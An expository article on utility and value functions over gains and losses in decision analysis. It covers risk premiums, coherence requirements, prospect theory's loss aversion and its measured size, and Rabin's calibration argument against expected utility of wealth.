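# Nonlinear utility for gains and losses in decision analysis and its coherence problems

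## Expected utility, gains and losses, and what coherence requires

Decision analysis uses formal models to help people choose when they cannot be sure of the results. Its main tool for choices about money is a curve that gives each possible result a number for its worth to the person choosing. An analyst can draw the curve on the person's total wealth, or on gains and losses from a reference point, the outcome that counts as zero. A curve on gains and losses is usually concave for gains (each further dollar adds less than the last), convex for losses (each further dollar lost hurts less than the last) and steeper for losses than for gains. Such curves fit much of how people choose under risk, but they can also lead a person to make contradictory choices. Decision theorists have argued since the 1970s about where these contradictions come from and how much they matter.

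### Gambles, certainty equivalents and risk premiums

A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its expected value is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Choices, Values, and Frames*, a 1984 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, describes a gamble with an 85% chance of $1,000 and a 15% chance of nothing. Its expected value is 0.85 × $1,000 + 0.15 × $0 = $850, yet a large majority of people prefer $800 for sure. Preferring a sure amount to a gamble with an equal or higher expected value is risk aversion. Preferring a gamble to a sure amount that equals or exceeds the gamble's expected value is risk seeking.

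Expected utility accounts for risk aversion by converting each outcome into a utility with a curve u, then taking the probability-weighted average of the utilities. If the curve is concave enough, the utility of $800 is more than 85% of the utility of $1,000, which explains the preference for the sure $800.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) describes a choice between a total wealth of $100,000 for sure and even chances of owning $95,000 or $105,000. The gamble's expected value is also $100,000. If the person's utility is the natural logarithm of wealth, the curve Daniel Bernoulli proposed in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the gamble's expected utility is ½ ln 95,000 + ½ ln 105,000, which equals the logarithm of about 99,875. The person therefore finds the gamble as good as owning about $99,875 for sure, and this amount is the gamble's certainty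 equivalent. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent, or about $125 in this case. It is positive for risk-averse people and negative for risk seekers.

Analysts also use certainty equivalents to measure a person's utility curve. *Choice Under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1990) describes the fractile method, in which the analyst sets u(0) = 0 and u(M) = 1 for some large sum M. These values can be chosen freely because only the shape of the curve affects choices. The analyst then asks for the certainty equivalent of an even chance of M or nothing. The answer must have a utility of ½. The certainty equivalent of an even chance of that amount or nothing has utility ¼, and that of an even chance of that amount or M has utility ¾. Further questions fill in the rest of the curve. Kahneman and Tversky reported that most people put the certainty equivalent of an even chance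 of 1,000 between 300 and 400. Someone who answers 350 values the first 350 as much as the next 650. These calculations assume that people give a 50% chance a weight of exactly one half, which is false under prospect theory.

### Total wealth or change

If W is present wealth and x is the change from a gamble, a utility of wealth, u(W + x), applies to the final total, while a value function, v(x), applies only to the change. Decision analysts usually work with the total, so a $20 bet on a coin becomes a choice between W and even chances of W + $20 and W − $20. Kahneman and Tversky called this representation psychologically unrealistic for small outcomes, which people normally think of as gains and losses.

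The two formulations can lead to different choices on the same gamble. Suppose again that the gamble gives even chances of owning $95,000 or $105,000, and that the alternative is owning $100,000 for sure. For easy arithmetic, let a gain of x have value √x and a loss of x have value −2√x. Someone who owns $95,000 today takes the sure thing, because a sure gain of $5,000 has value 70.7, while an even chance of gaining $10,000 or nothing has value ½ × 100 = 50. Someone who owns $105,000 gambles, because a sure loss of $5,000 has value −141.4, while an even chance of losing $10,000 or nothing has value ½ × (−200) = −100.

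| Wealth today (reference point) | The gamble as a change | Certainty equivalent with v, as final wealth | Risk premium with v | Choice with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95,000 | nothing or +$10,000 | $97,500 | $2,500 | sure $100,000 |
| $100,000 | −$5,000 or +$5,000 | $99,687.50 | $312.50 | sure $100,000 |
| $105,000 | −$10,000 or nothing | $102,500 | −$2,500 | gamble |

With logarithmic utility of wealth, the certainty equivalent is $99,875 in every row, so the sure $100,000 is always preferred. Any utility of wealth must give the same choice in every row, because it assigns one value to owning $100,000 however the owner got there.

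The three people disagree because the reference point moves with each person's starting position. If it stayed at $100,000, v would be a utility of wealth, and all three would value the gamble at $99,687.50 despite the kink at $100,000. Two people with different wealth may well feel differently about risk, so their disagreement is not a contradiction. It becomes one when the same person can look at the same choice from either starting point.

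Kahneman and Tversky wrote that, strictly, value depends on both the starting position and the change, so each level of assets has its own curve for v. They used a single curve because moderate differences in assets seemed to change people's rankings of gambles very little.

The wealth formulation is much older. Bernoulli assumed that a small increase in wealth adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, which makes the curve logarithmic. His curve resolved the St Petersburg paradox, a coin game that pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 if it comes on the second, $4 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, but Machina puts the certainty equivalent at about $9 for a person with logarithmic utility and $50,000. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its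 modern foundation in axioms of rational preference. Harry Markowitz, in "The Utility of Wealth" (1952), then centered the curve on a person's customary wealth. According to Scholten and Read's *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, people he asked informally preferred a one-in-ten chance of $1 to a sure 10 cents, but a sure $1 million to a one-in-ten chance of $10 million, and with losses both preferences reversed. To fit these answers, his curve switches between concave and convex three times. When Scholten and Read put such choices to many more people, most followed his pattern for gains, but for losses they fell into five groups. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory of 1979 kept gains and losses but used a simpler curve, concave above the reference point and convex below it, and replaced stated probabilities with decision weights.

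### Constant absolute risk aversion

The cost of a given risk falls as wealth rises on Bernoulli's curve. He imagined a gambler with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair, even bet. The gambler's position is then worth √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, so the bet costs him more than 13. If he starts with 200 ducats and makes the same bet, his position is worth √(150 × 250), or about 194 ducats, so the bet costs him only about 6.

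Constant absolute risk aversion is the opposite assumption: the risk attitude stays the same when the same sum is added to every outcome, so the bet costs both gamblers the same. The assumption fixes the form of the curve. Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt measured risk aversion by the index −u″(w)/u′(w), the curvature of u relative to its slope. Setting this index equal to a constant a and integrating twice gives, up to a choice of scale and origin,

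u(w) = (1 − e^(−aw)) / a.

The curve is concave when a is positive, convex when a is negative, and approaches the straight line u(w) = w as a goes to zero.

Wealth does not affect how an exponential utility curve ranks gambles, because e^(−a(W + x)) = e^(−aW) × e^(−ax) and the factor containing W is the same positive number for every option. With a = 1/100,000, an even chance of gaining or losing $5,000 has a risk premium of about $125 at any level of wealth. Under logarithmic utility, the same bet has a premium of about $1,340 at a wealth of $10,000, $125 at $100,000 and $12.50 at $1 million.

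A curve that is concave for gains and convex for losses cannot have this property throughout, as the first and last rows of the table show. Subtracting $10,000 from both outcomes of the gamble changed the risk premium from $2,500 to −$2,500.

### Four demands of coherence

Coherence here means that a person's choices do not contradict one another. It does not limit what people may want or how much they may fear risk. Four requirements make this definition precise.

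- The same option gets the same ranking, however anyone describes it. A $2,000 bonus with a sure $500 deduction is the same as a $1,000 bonus with a sure $500 on top, so a person who would refuse one in favor of some alternative should refuse the other too. Framing consistency is this demand applied to the choice between describing outcomes as changes and describing them as final wealth.
- Nobody should end up with a dominated total. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount, and a higher chance for some amount. A person who accepts a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $12 on tails, and also a bet on the same toss that wins $10 on tails and loses $12 on heads, has agreed to lose $2 for certain.
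- Preferences do not run in a circle. A traveler who prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Vienna and Vienna to Lisbon would pay a dollar for each swap and, after three swaps, hold the original ticket with $3 less.
- People keep to their plans unless they learn something. If someone decides before a coin toss to take $300 rather than a gamble should heads come up, then she should take the $300 when heads comes up. Seeing heads gives her no reason to change, because her plan already provided for it.

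A person who maximizes the expected utility of total final wealth, using a fixed, increasing utility curve, meets all four requirements. Her ranking depends only on the probabilities of each level of final wealth, so redescribing an option doesn't change its rank. Each option gets a single number, so her preferences cannot cycle. Moving probability from a lower total to a higher one always raises expected utility, so she never picks a dominated total as long as she adds up everything she has accepted. Outcomes after heads and after tails enter expected utility as separate terms, so the option that does better after heads also looks better before the toss.

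Kahneman and Tversky held that every analysis of rational choice includes dominance and invariance (their name for the first demand), while theorists disagree about the substitution axiom. That axiom, often called independence, requires a person who prefers A to B to prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. Machina gives the usual defense of it with a coin toss. If tails comes up, the person gets C whether she chose A or B, and if heads comes up, she is in effect back at a plain choice between A and B. The disputed step is treating those two choices as the same, since someone who has just missed out on a splendid C may reasonably, or at least understandably, be less willing to take a risk than someone who never had a chance of it. She could violate the axiom in this way and still keep every plan she made, so keeping to plans is a weaker requirement than the axiom.

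Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, broke the axiom when he first met a famous pair of test problems, and on reflection decided that he had made a mistake. But Machina reports that when three sets of experimenters gave subjects written arguments for and against the expected utility answers, none found a predominant net shift toward those answers.

### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories

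How much a violation of these demands counts against a theory depends on the theory's purpose. *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, by Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, separates the descriptive study of how people decide, the normative study of how rational people should decide, and the prescriptive study of how to help ordinary people who aspire to rationality decide better. For the choice between $800 and an 85% chance of $1,000, a descriptive theory has to predict that most people take the $800. A normative theory has to determine whether that preference is consistent with the person's other choices. Prescriptive work starts with a particular client who has to choose and the reasoning that client can manage.

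A value function can be used in any of the three roles, but doing well in one doesn't mean it will do well in the others. Prospect theory is a descriptive theory. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that its departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences", including inconsistencies, intransitivities and violations of dominance. They expected people to correct such choices when they noticed the problem, and the anomalies to persist where people had no chance to notice it.

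By 1984 Kahneman and Tversky were less hopeful that people would correct inconsistent preferences. Respondents who saw that they had given conflicting answers to two versions of one problem were typically puzzled. Even after rereading the problems, they wanted to keep both answers and also to be consistent. This makes it hard to say what an analyst should advise. Business schools had long told their students to think only in terms of total wealth, but Kahneman and Tversky thought that advice "easier to give than to follow". As a more modest precaution, they recommended deliberately framing a decision in more than one way to see whether the preference stays the same.

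## The value curve: its shape, formulas and measured size

The value function of prospect theory has three features: reference dependence, diminishing sensitivity and loss aversion. Each affects choices in its own way.

Because of reference dependence, the same final sums in the earlier example were gains for the person who had $95,000 and losses for the person who had $105,000.

Diminishing sensitivity means that a change matters less the farther it lies from the reference point, so the value curve bends on each side of that point. If people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities, this bend makes them risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses. That is why the owner of $95,000 took the sure gain, while the owner of $105,000 gambled to avoid a sure loss.

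Loss aversion means that the curve is steeper at a loss of any size than at a gain of the same size. It explains why someone refuses an even chance of winning or losing $100, which diminishing sensitivity cannot. If the two halves of the curve mirrored each other, v(100) and v(−100) would cancel, and the person would be indifferent. A steeper loss side makes the sum negative. Loss aversion does not affect choices in which every possible outcome is a loss, because it scales up all losses in the same proportion. Researchers therefore need mixed gambles, which contain both a gain and a loss, to measure it.

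Two questions in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) show how local loss aversion is. Subjects first considered even chances of winning $50 or losing $20. The researchers raised the possible loss to $50 and looked for the prize that would make up for it. The median answer was $112, so an extra $30 of possible loss required an extra $62 of possible gain. The second question added $70 to every fixed amount, so that subjects could no longer lose money. They then accepted $30 less on the smaller prize in return for only $29 more on the larger one. A utility function for wealth would have to curve implausibly sharply to produce such a difference from a shift of $70.

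### The power formula

Tversky and Kahneman gave the curve a formula with three parameters:

v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

In the power value function, exponents α and β below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity, and a coefficient λ above 1 produces loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman chose power functions because multiplying all the stakes by a number multiplied their subjects' certainty equivalents by roughly the same number. Within their theory, only power functions make certainty equivalents scale exactly in proportion to the stakes.

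The data came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions and received a flat $25. A computer showed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A finer set of seven amounts then narrowed down the certainty equivalent. The students did this for 56 gambles that had only gains or only losses, and answered eight further questions, most of them about mixed gambles. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to each student separately. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25.

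In a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing $100, the gain is worth 100^0.88 = 57.5 and the loss −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5. If each outcome has a weight of one half, the gamble is worth ½ × 57.5 − ½ × 129.5 = −36. The certainty equivalent is a sure loss of c dollars, where −2.25 × c^0.88 = −36, which gives c = 23.3. The person would therefore pay up to about $23 to avoid the gamble. Since the expected value is zero, $23 is also the risk premium. Using the probability weights that Tversky and Kahneman estimated lowers the figure only to about $22.

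The formula also implies that a person who might lose $100 needs a prize of 100 × 2.25^(1/0.88), or about $251, to accept the bet. The median student asked for only $202, which taken alone implies a λ of about 1.9, but one formula fitted to 64 questions need not match every answer.

An exponent of 0.88 bends the curve very little. Without probability weighting, it gives an even chance of $100 or nothing a certainty equivalent of $45, while the students' median was $36. Most of that difference comes from probability weighting, because people treat a 50% chance as if it were somewhat smaller. An analyst therefore cannot reliably infer the curvature of v from risk aversion for gains without also measuring the weights.

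### Curves from business decisions

Decision analysts had drawn curves of this kind for individual clients and managers before prospect theory. Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978) collected thirty of them for *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*. Thirteen came from a study by Swalm in the *Harvard Business Review* and ten from Grayson's book on oil and gas operators. The other seven were for two contractors, a grain farmer, a college professor and three people who answered questions about chemical investments. All the curves covered changes of many thousands of dollars or large swings in the return on an investment.

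Fishburn and Kochenberger picked a target point on each curve by eye. The target was the point of no gain in 23 of the 30 cases and a 20% return for the chemical investments. They then fitted straight lines, power functions and exponential functions separately to the points below and above the target. In 28 cases they had enough points to classify both halves of the curve.

| | Concave above target | Convex above target |
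|---|---|---|
| Convex below target | 13 | 5 |
| Concave below target | 3 | 7 |

The prospect theory shape was the most common, but it described fewer than half of the curves. The exact opposite shape came second, with seven curves. Only three curves were concave for both gains and losses, which was and largely still is the standard assumption in economics.

The evidence for a steeper loss side was much stronger. The median ratio of the slope below the target to the slope above it was about 4.9 with the straight lines and 4.7 with the exponential functions, or about 4.8 overall. Every curve was steeper below the target by at least one of these methods. But the two methods often disagreed about individual curves. One of Grayson's operators had a ratio of 23 by straight lines and 33,000 by exponentials, and the two sets of ratios were uncorrelated across most of the sample. Fishburn and Kochenberger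 thought the lack of correlation made their conclusion more robust. It does support the claim that the loss side is steeper, but it also makes the size of the ratio hard to trust. Choosing the target by eye may also have inflated the ratio, since people tend to pick the sharpest bend. Fishburn and Kochenberger also warned that they had not drawn their cases at random.

Laughhunn, Payne and Crum (1980), in *Managerial Risk Preferences for Below-Target Returns*, studied losses with a larger group and a single method. They recruited 237 managers from 53 firms in the United States, Canada, West Germany and the Netherlands, and 224 gave usable answers. Each manager first chose between a sure loss of $10 and an even chance of losing $20 or nothing. Those who gambled then compared the same sure loss with gambles that had a higher chance of losing $20 and a prize that kept the expected value at −$10.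 With a 95% chance of losing, for example, the prize was $180. For a manager who became indifferent at a probability p of losing, the exponent for losses was log(1/p)/log 2. Indifference at 75% gives an exponent of 0.42, which makes the curve convex.

Of the 224 managers, 158 (71%) had an average exponent below 1 across the stakes they faced. Some managers imagined risking their own money, others their company's, and for two groups the researchers multiplied the amounts by 1,000 or 100,000. The share with exponents below 1 ranged from 83% in two groups to 55% in the group with the largest stakes, but the groups did not differ significantly. The first question alone determines whether a manager is classed as risk seeking or risk averse, and it involves no gains, so loss aversion cannot have affected the result. Probability weighting could have, because anyone who gives a 50% chance of a loss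 less than half weight will tend to gamble even if their value curve is straight.

The 75 managers with the largest stakes also answered questions in which one outcome was a $20 million loss that might bankrupt the firm. On these questions 48 of them (64%) were risk-averse, compared with 34 when the losses were survivable. A curve that is convex for all losses is therefore wrong for losses that would ruin the decision maker. All these choices were hypothetical, and this sample was not random either.

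### Estimates since 1992

Economists still often use Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 as the typical size of loss aversion, although it comes from 25 students whose pay did not depend on their answers. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combines 607 estimates from 150 articles, covering the years 1992 to 2017. It reports a mean coefficient of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Both 2.25 and Fishburn and Kochenberger's 4.8 are above that range.

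*Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, a 2021 working paper by Brown, Imai and colleagues, treats each published number as a noisy estimate of the true value in its own study and lets the true values differ from one paper to the next. They differ a lot. When researchers fitted one loss-aversion coefficient to all their subjects together, the middle half of the results ran from 1.28 to 2.21. Known features of the studies, such as the subject pool, the type of reward and the formula, explained only about 14% of the variance between observations. The result also depends heavily on how researchers summarize their subjects. In 85 cases the same study gave both the mean and the median of its subjects' coefficients, and the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few people with very large coefficients pull the mean up, so the median better describes a typical subject.

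Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find loss aversion. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower, which would put the average near 1.7, but the difference could be due to chance. A more troubling sign of this bias is that many of the most precise estimates are close to 1, which means no loss aversion. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a coefficient cannot fall below zero, so low estimates automatically have small standard errors. They also point out that the cluster appears only among studies that reported standard errors, and it is hard to see why journals would be biased toward those studies alone.

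*A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) used the raw data of 17 articles on mixed gambles instead of published coefficients, and fitted one model to all of them, with the same exponent for gains and losses. The 19 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient averaged 1.31. If the curve is straight on each side and both halves of an even bet get equal weight, a person with a coefficient of 1.31 needs a prize of $131 to risk losing $100, and a person with 1.955 needs about $196. An earlier meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices, by Neumann and Böckenholt, gave 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model.

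Walasek and colleagues used a more uniform method, but on a much smaller and narrower set of studies, and they left out experiments that adapted their questions to earlier answers. Neither meta-analysis is conclusive, but a typical loss-aversion coefficient between 1.3 and 2 is consistent with both. An analyst who needs a number for a particular person would do better to measure it than to use a published estimate.

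### When the coefficient depends on the currency

A defect in the power formula affects many of these estimates. A loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain at every size x only if the two exponents are equal. Otherwise the ratio is λx^(β−α), which changes with x. With α = 0.8, β = 0.9 and λ = 2, a loss of 1 unit weighs twice as much as an equal gain, but a loss of 100 units weighs about 3.2 times as much (2 × 100^0.1).

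The formula can give different answers about the same bet depending on the unit of money, which is arbitrary. Suppose a person is offered an even chance of winning $3 or losing $1. In dollars, the gain is worth 3^0.8 = 2.4 and the loss −2 × 1^0.9 = −2, so the formula predicts that the person accepts. In cents, the gain is worth 300^0.8 = 95.9 and the loss −2 × 100^0.9 = −126.2, so it predicts that the person refuses.

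An analyst can prevent the reversal by converting λ along with the money. The same preferences then have a λ of 2 in dollars, 1.26 in cents and almost exactly 1 in tenths of a cent. This keeps the choices consistent, but λ no longer measures how loss-averse a person is, and two people's λ values are comparable only if their exponents match.

This is a practical problem because exponents often differ. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013), in *Is There One Unifying Concept of Utility?*, report that earlier measurements generally found a straighter curve for losses than for gains. Of the 302 power-function estimates that Brown and colleagues classified, 112 did not assume equal exponents. The 2.25 is a median of 25 individual coefficients. For any student whose two exponents differed, λ is the ratio of loss value to gain value only at $1, but the smallest loss in the mixed gambles was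 $20.

In *An Index of Loss Aversion*, Köbberling and Wakker (2005) proposed measuring loss aversion as the slope of the value function v just below the reference point divided by its slope just above. Changing the currency multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The index also separates loss aversion from the two other sources of risk attitude in prospect theory, the curvature of v on each side and the weighting of probabilities.

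The index does not rescue a power function with unequal exponents. Both slopes become infinite at zero, and their ratio goes to zero or infinity depending on which exponent is larger. In the example above it goes to zero, which would make the person infinitely fond of tiny symmetric bets. The analyst must either set the exponents equal or choose another curve. A common choice is the exponential curve of constant absolute risk aversion, applied separately to gains and losses:

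v(x) = (1 − e^(−μx))/μ for gains

v(x) = −λ(1 − e^(νx))/ν for losses

Without λ, both halves have a slope of 1 at zero, so λ is Köbberling and Wakker's index for any μ and ν. Fishburn and Kochenberger in effect computed this index in 1978 when they compared the slopes of their exponential fits at the target. They did not use their power fits for the comparison because they had noted that these have no usable slope at that point.

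An exponential curve levels off, however, and can never exceed 1/μ for gains, so money beyond a certain sum may add almost no value. In *Accommodating stake effects under prospect theory*, Bouchouicha and Vieider (2017) compared the power, exponential and logarithmic curves in one experiment with real payments for gains and another with hypothetical gains and losses, some of them very large. People were often risk-seeking for small gains and became risk-averse as the amounts grew. The power function fitted worst because it makes certainty equivalents grow in proportion to the stakes. The logarithmic curve fitted best, with v(x) = ln(1 + γx)/γ for gains and a matching curve for losses multiplied by λ. It never levels off, and it also has a slope of 1 at zero, so λ is again the index of loss aversion.

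The definition of the loss-aversion coefficient can affect its measured size as much as the choice of subjects can. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, measured the curve without assuming that people weight the probabilities of gains and losses alike. The median coefficient was 1.7 when they compared losses with gains of the same size and 2.5 when they compared slopes at zero. Subjects answer questions about nonzero sums of money, so researchers have to extrapolate the slopes at zero, and the coefficient based on them depends partly on the curve they fit.

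### Is there loss aversion at small stakes?

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general feature of choice. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, reviewed studies in which people weighted losses and gains equally and others that found the usual asymmetry. They showed that small changes in the wording of two well-known experiments could remove the effect, and concluded that it disappears when the stakes are small. The economist Jason Collins reviewed the criticisms in *The case against loss aversion* (2019) and similarly argued that the effect depends on whether the stakes are material and on whether refusing the bet counts as the status quo.

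*Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* replied directly to the critics, who had used a test from 1979. Under this test, a loss-averse person should prefer an even chance of winning or losing a small sum to the same bet with a larger sum. The test is valid in the original version of prospect theory, which weights the probabilities of gains and losses in the same way. The 1992 version allows different weights, so a person whose curve has a kink at zero may still accept a symmetric bet if the chance of winning gets more weight than the chance of losing.

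The reply is logically sound, but it requires an even chance of a gain to get more weight than an even chance of a loss. In Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, the loss gets about 8% more weight, which should make symmetric bets look worse. To show that the defense works in a particular experiment, researchers would have to measure the subjects' weights as well as their choices. For an analyst who only wants to know whether a client will take a $10 bet, it makes little difference whether a refusal comes from the kink or from the weights.

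Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates and 94 MBA students 100 choices each and paid them for one choice picked at random. In some choices, subjects received money first and could then lose part of it. Most of them subtracted the loss and judged the option by the final payment, so losing $20 out of $70 was the same to them as winning $50. A theory without a reference point described the data better than prospect theory. Prospect theory did somewhat better when subjects had earned the money they could lose.

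Harrison and Swarthout called the result "devastating" for applying the 1992 theory to those subjects. But a coefficient near 1 could mean either that the subjects had no loss aversion or that their curve had a kink at a point none of the bets could reach, such as the amount they had before they walked into the laboratory. Loss aversion also may not be a fixed trait. When Abdellaoui and colleagues measured it in the same people for risky choices and for choices about when to receive money, the two measurements were uncorrelated.

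## Changes or total wealth: what small and large stakes show

Returning to a utility of total wealth would remedy incoherent choices, because it meets all four demands of coherence, but it fits poorly with how people treat small bets. Many people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. A concave utility of total wealth can produce that refusal only if it bends so sharply that the same people would also have to refuse enormously favorable bets for larger sums.

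### Rabin's calibration argument

Economists had long known that a person with a smooth utility of wealth is almost indifferent to risk when the stakes are tiny. Matthew Rabin proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this holds for fairly large stakes too. His theorem assumes only that the utility curve rises and is concave. Cox and Sadiraj, in *Small- and Large-Stakes Risk Aversion*, give a simple version of the argument for someone who refuses the $100/$110 bet at every wealth level w above $100.

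1. Refusing the bet means that winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away: u(w + 110) − u(w) ≤ u(w) − u(w − 100).
2. On a concave curve, the last dollar won is worth the least and the last dollar lost is worth the most. The gain is therefore worth at least 110 × u′(w + 110) and the loss at most 100 × u′(w − 100), where u′ is the utility of one more dollar. Combined with step 1, this gives u′(w + 110) ≤ (10/11) × u′(w − 100). A dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to the person once she is $210 richer.
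3. She would also refuse the bet if she were $210 richer, and again if she were $420 richer, so the value of a dollar keeps falling by at least that factor. After $2,100 a dollar is worth at most 39% of what it was, and after $21,000 less than one ten-thousandth.
4. Her first $210 of winnings is worth at most 210 × u′(w), the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … never exceeds 11. No prize, however large, can be worth more to her than 2,310 × u′(w).
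5. Losses grow in the other direction. Each further $210 lost hurts at least 11/10 as much as the $210 before it, and eight such steps add up to more than 2,310 × u′(w).

She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin's theorem gives a tighter limit of $1,000. The table shows some examples from his shorter account, *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (2000).

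| If she always refuses an even chance to | she must also refuse an even chance to |
|---|---|
| lose $10 or win $11 | lose $100 or win any sum |
| lose $100 or win $101 | lose $10,000 or win any sum |
| lose $100 or win $105 | lose $2,000 or win any sum |
| lose $100 or win $110 | lose $1,000 or win any sum |
| lose $1,000 or win $1,050 | lose $20,000 or win any sum |
| lose $10,000 or win $11,000 | lose $100,000 or win any sum |

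The argument still works if the person refuses the small bet only at some levels of wealth. Suppose she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she owns less than $350,000, and all we know about her utility curve above that sum is that it is not convex. At a wealth of $340,000, she must still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Her curve flattens so much below $350,000 that money above that sum adds very little utility.

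A sensible utility curve over total wealth allows little risk aversion at small stakes. A person with logarithmic utility refuses the $100/$110 bet only if she owns $1,100 or less in total. With $100,000, she values the bet at a sure $4.94, just below its expected value of $5. A person with exponential utility, which has constant absolute risk aversion, refuses the bet only if her coefficient is at least about 1/1,100. She then also refuses any 50-50 bet with a possible loss of about $760 or more, however large the prize.

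An analyst who treats a client's cautious answers about modest sums as points on a utility curve over total wealth, then uses that curve to judge a large investment, will give advice that is far too cautious. Rabin found a similar confusion in laboratory experiments. Some researchers pay subjects in chances of winning a fixed prize to make them risk neutral, because under expected utility a 10% chance is worth exactly twice a 5% chance whatever the shape of the curve. But expected utility also implies that subjects are already practically risk neutral about the $10 or $20 at stake, so the procedure is needed only if the theory that justifies it is false.

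### What a kink changes

Suppose instead that a person values changes in wealth in proportion to their size, but counts each dollar lost as much as two dollars won. An even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 is worth ½ × 110 − ½ × 200 = −45 to her, so she refuses it. She accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 if the prize exceeds $2,000, so refusing the small bet no longer commits her to an absurd refusal of the large one.

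Rabin's argument fails for her at step 3. When she becomes $210 richer, her reference point and the kink both move up by $210, so the same kink makes her refuse the bet at both levels of wealth. We therefore cannot infer from her refusals how quickly extra money loses value for her between those levels.

*Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem* (Wakker, 2005) made this distinction precise. Suppose a person who is already $210 richer is offered an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. Suppose instead that, at her present wealth, she must choose between a sure $210 and an even chance of $110 or $320. A utility of wealth has to treat these as the same choice because the final sums are identical. With the two straight lines, she refuses the first gamble but takes the second, because the sure $210 is worth 210 and the gamble 215. The value function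 avoids Rabin's paradox by giving up framing consistency.

In *Resolving Rabin's paradox* (2020), Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues looked for this inconsistency in 77 students in Rotterdam. Two students in each session played one of their choices for real money. When offered an even chance of losing €10 or winning €11, 88% refused. The researchers then measured how each student weighted probabilities and adjusted the odds so that the gain and the loss received equal weight. With these odds, 87% refused, which suggests that probability weighting was not the reason for the refusals.

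The last two questions offered the same final sums in two ways. In one, students first received some money and then chose whether to risk €10 of it to win €11. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and a gamble on €21 or nothing. The safe option was chosen by 78% in the version with a loss and 62% in the version without one. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that loss aversion was the only cause of the paradox. The 16-point gap shows that the description mattered, but a kink in utility at the money already in hand cannot explain why 62% still chose the safe option when the gamble involved no loss. Some of them may have treated the sure €10 as already theirs, or given the better outcome less weight than its stated probability.

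### Which quantity does expected utility require?

Cox and Sadiraj objected that Rabin had refuted only one expected-utility model, not expected utility as such. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain preferences among gambles over "prizes" but don't specify what the prizes are. They can be final wealth or income, meaning the change in wealth. For example, Cox and Sadiraj took the utility of an income y to be y^0.9 when y is at least 1 and 0.9y + 0.1 below that. A person with this curve rejects an even chance of losing $100 or winning less than about $149, yet she accepts an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning $3,412. The curve is concave and has no kink, which is only one way to make such a curve cautious about small bets. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to it because its zero point moves with the person's wealth.

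A utility of income cannot describe how a person's attitude to risk depends on her wealth, so Cox and Sadiraj also proposed a utility u(w, y) that treats initial wealth and income separately. It allows her to become more willing to take risks as she grows richer, even if she does not evaluate each prize as part of her total wealth. The proposal matters for auction theory, where economists widely use utility of income.

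Wakker replied that a utility of income with a moving zero is the same as prospect theory's reference dependence. He considered it a descriptive theory with no claim to be rational, because it lets a person treat $5 in her pocket and $15 in her hand differently from $10 in each. The dispute is partly about words, as Wakker more or less admitted, but it also concerns consistency. The axioms guarantee consistent choices among gambles over a single list of prizes, but they don't prevent inconsistency when the same final sums are described with different lists. Cox and Sadiraj acknowledged that their model does not rule out such anomalies and set them aside. Anyone who wants expected utility to be a standard of rationality, and not only a formula, needs a reason for choosing the prizes. The usual reason for choosing final wealth is that it keeps choices consistent across framings.

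Cox and Sadiraj then applied the calibration argument to the other theories. If someone prefers a sure x dollars to an even chance of x − 100 or x + 110, for every x above 100, then by Rabin's reasoning she must also prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any sum, however large. Loss aversion plays no role, since all the outcomes are gains. The conclusion holds whether utility is defined on income or on wealth. Under prospect theory, the rejected bet has to be more favorable, because Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give an even chance of the better prize a weight of only 0.42. A person who prefers a sure x to an even chance of x − 75 or x + 110, for every x above 75, must make the same absurd choice.

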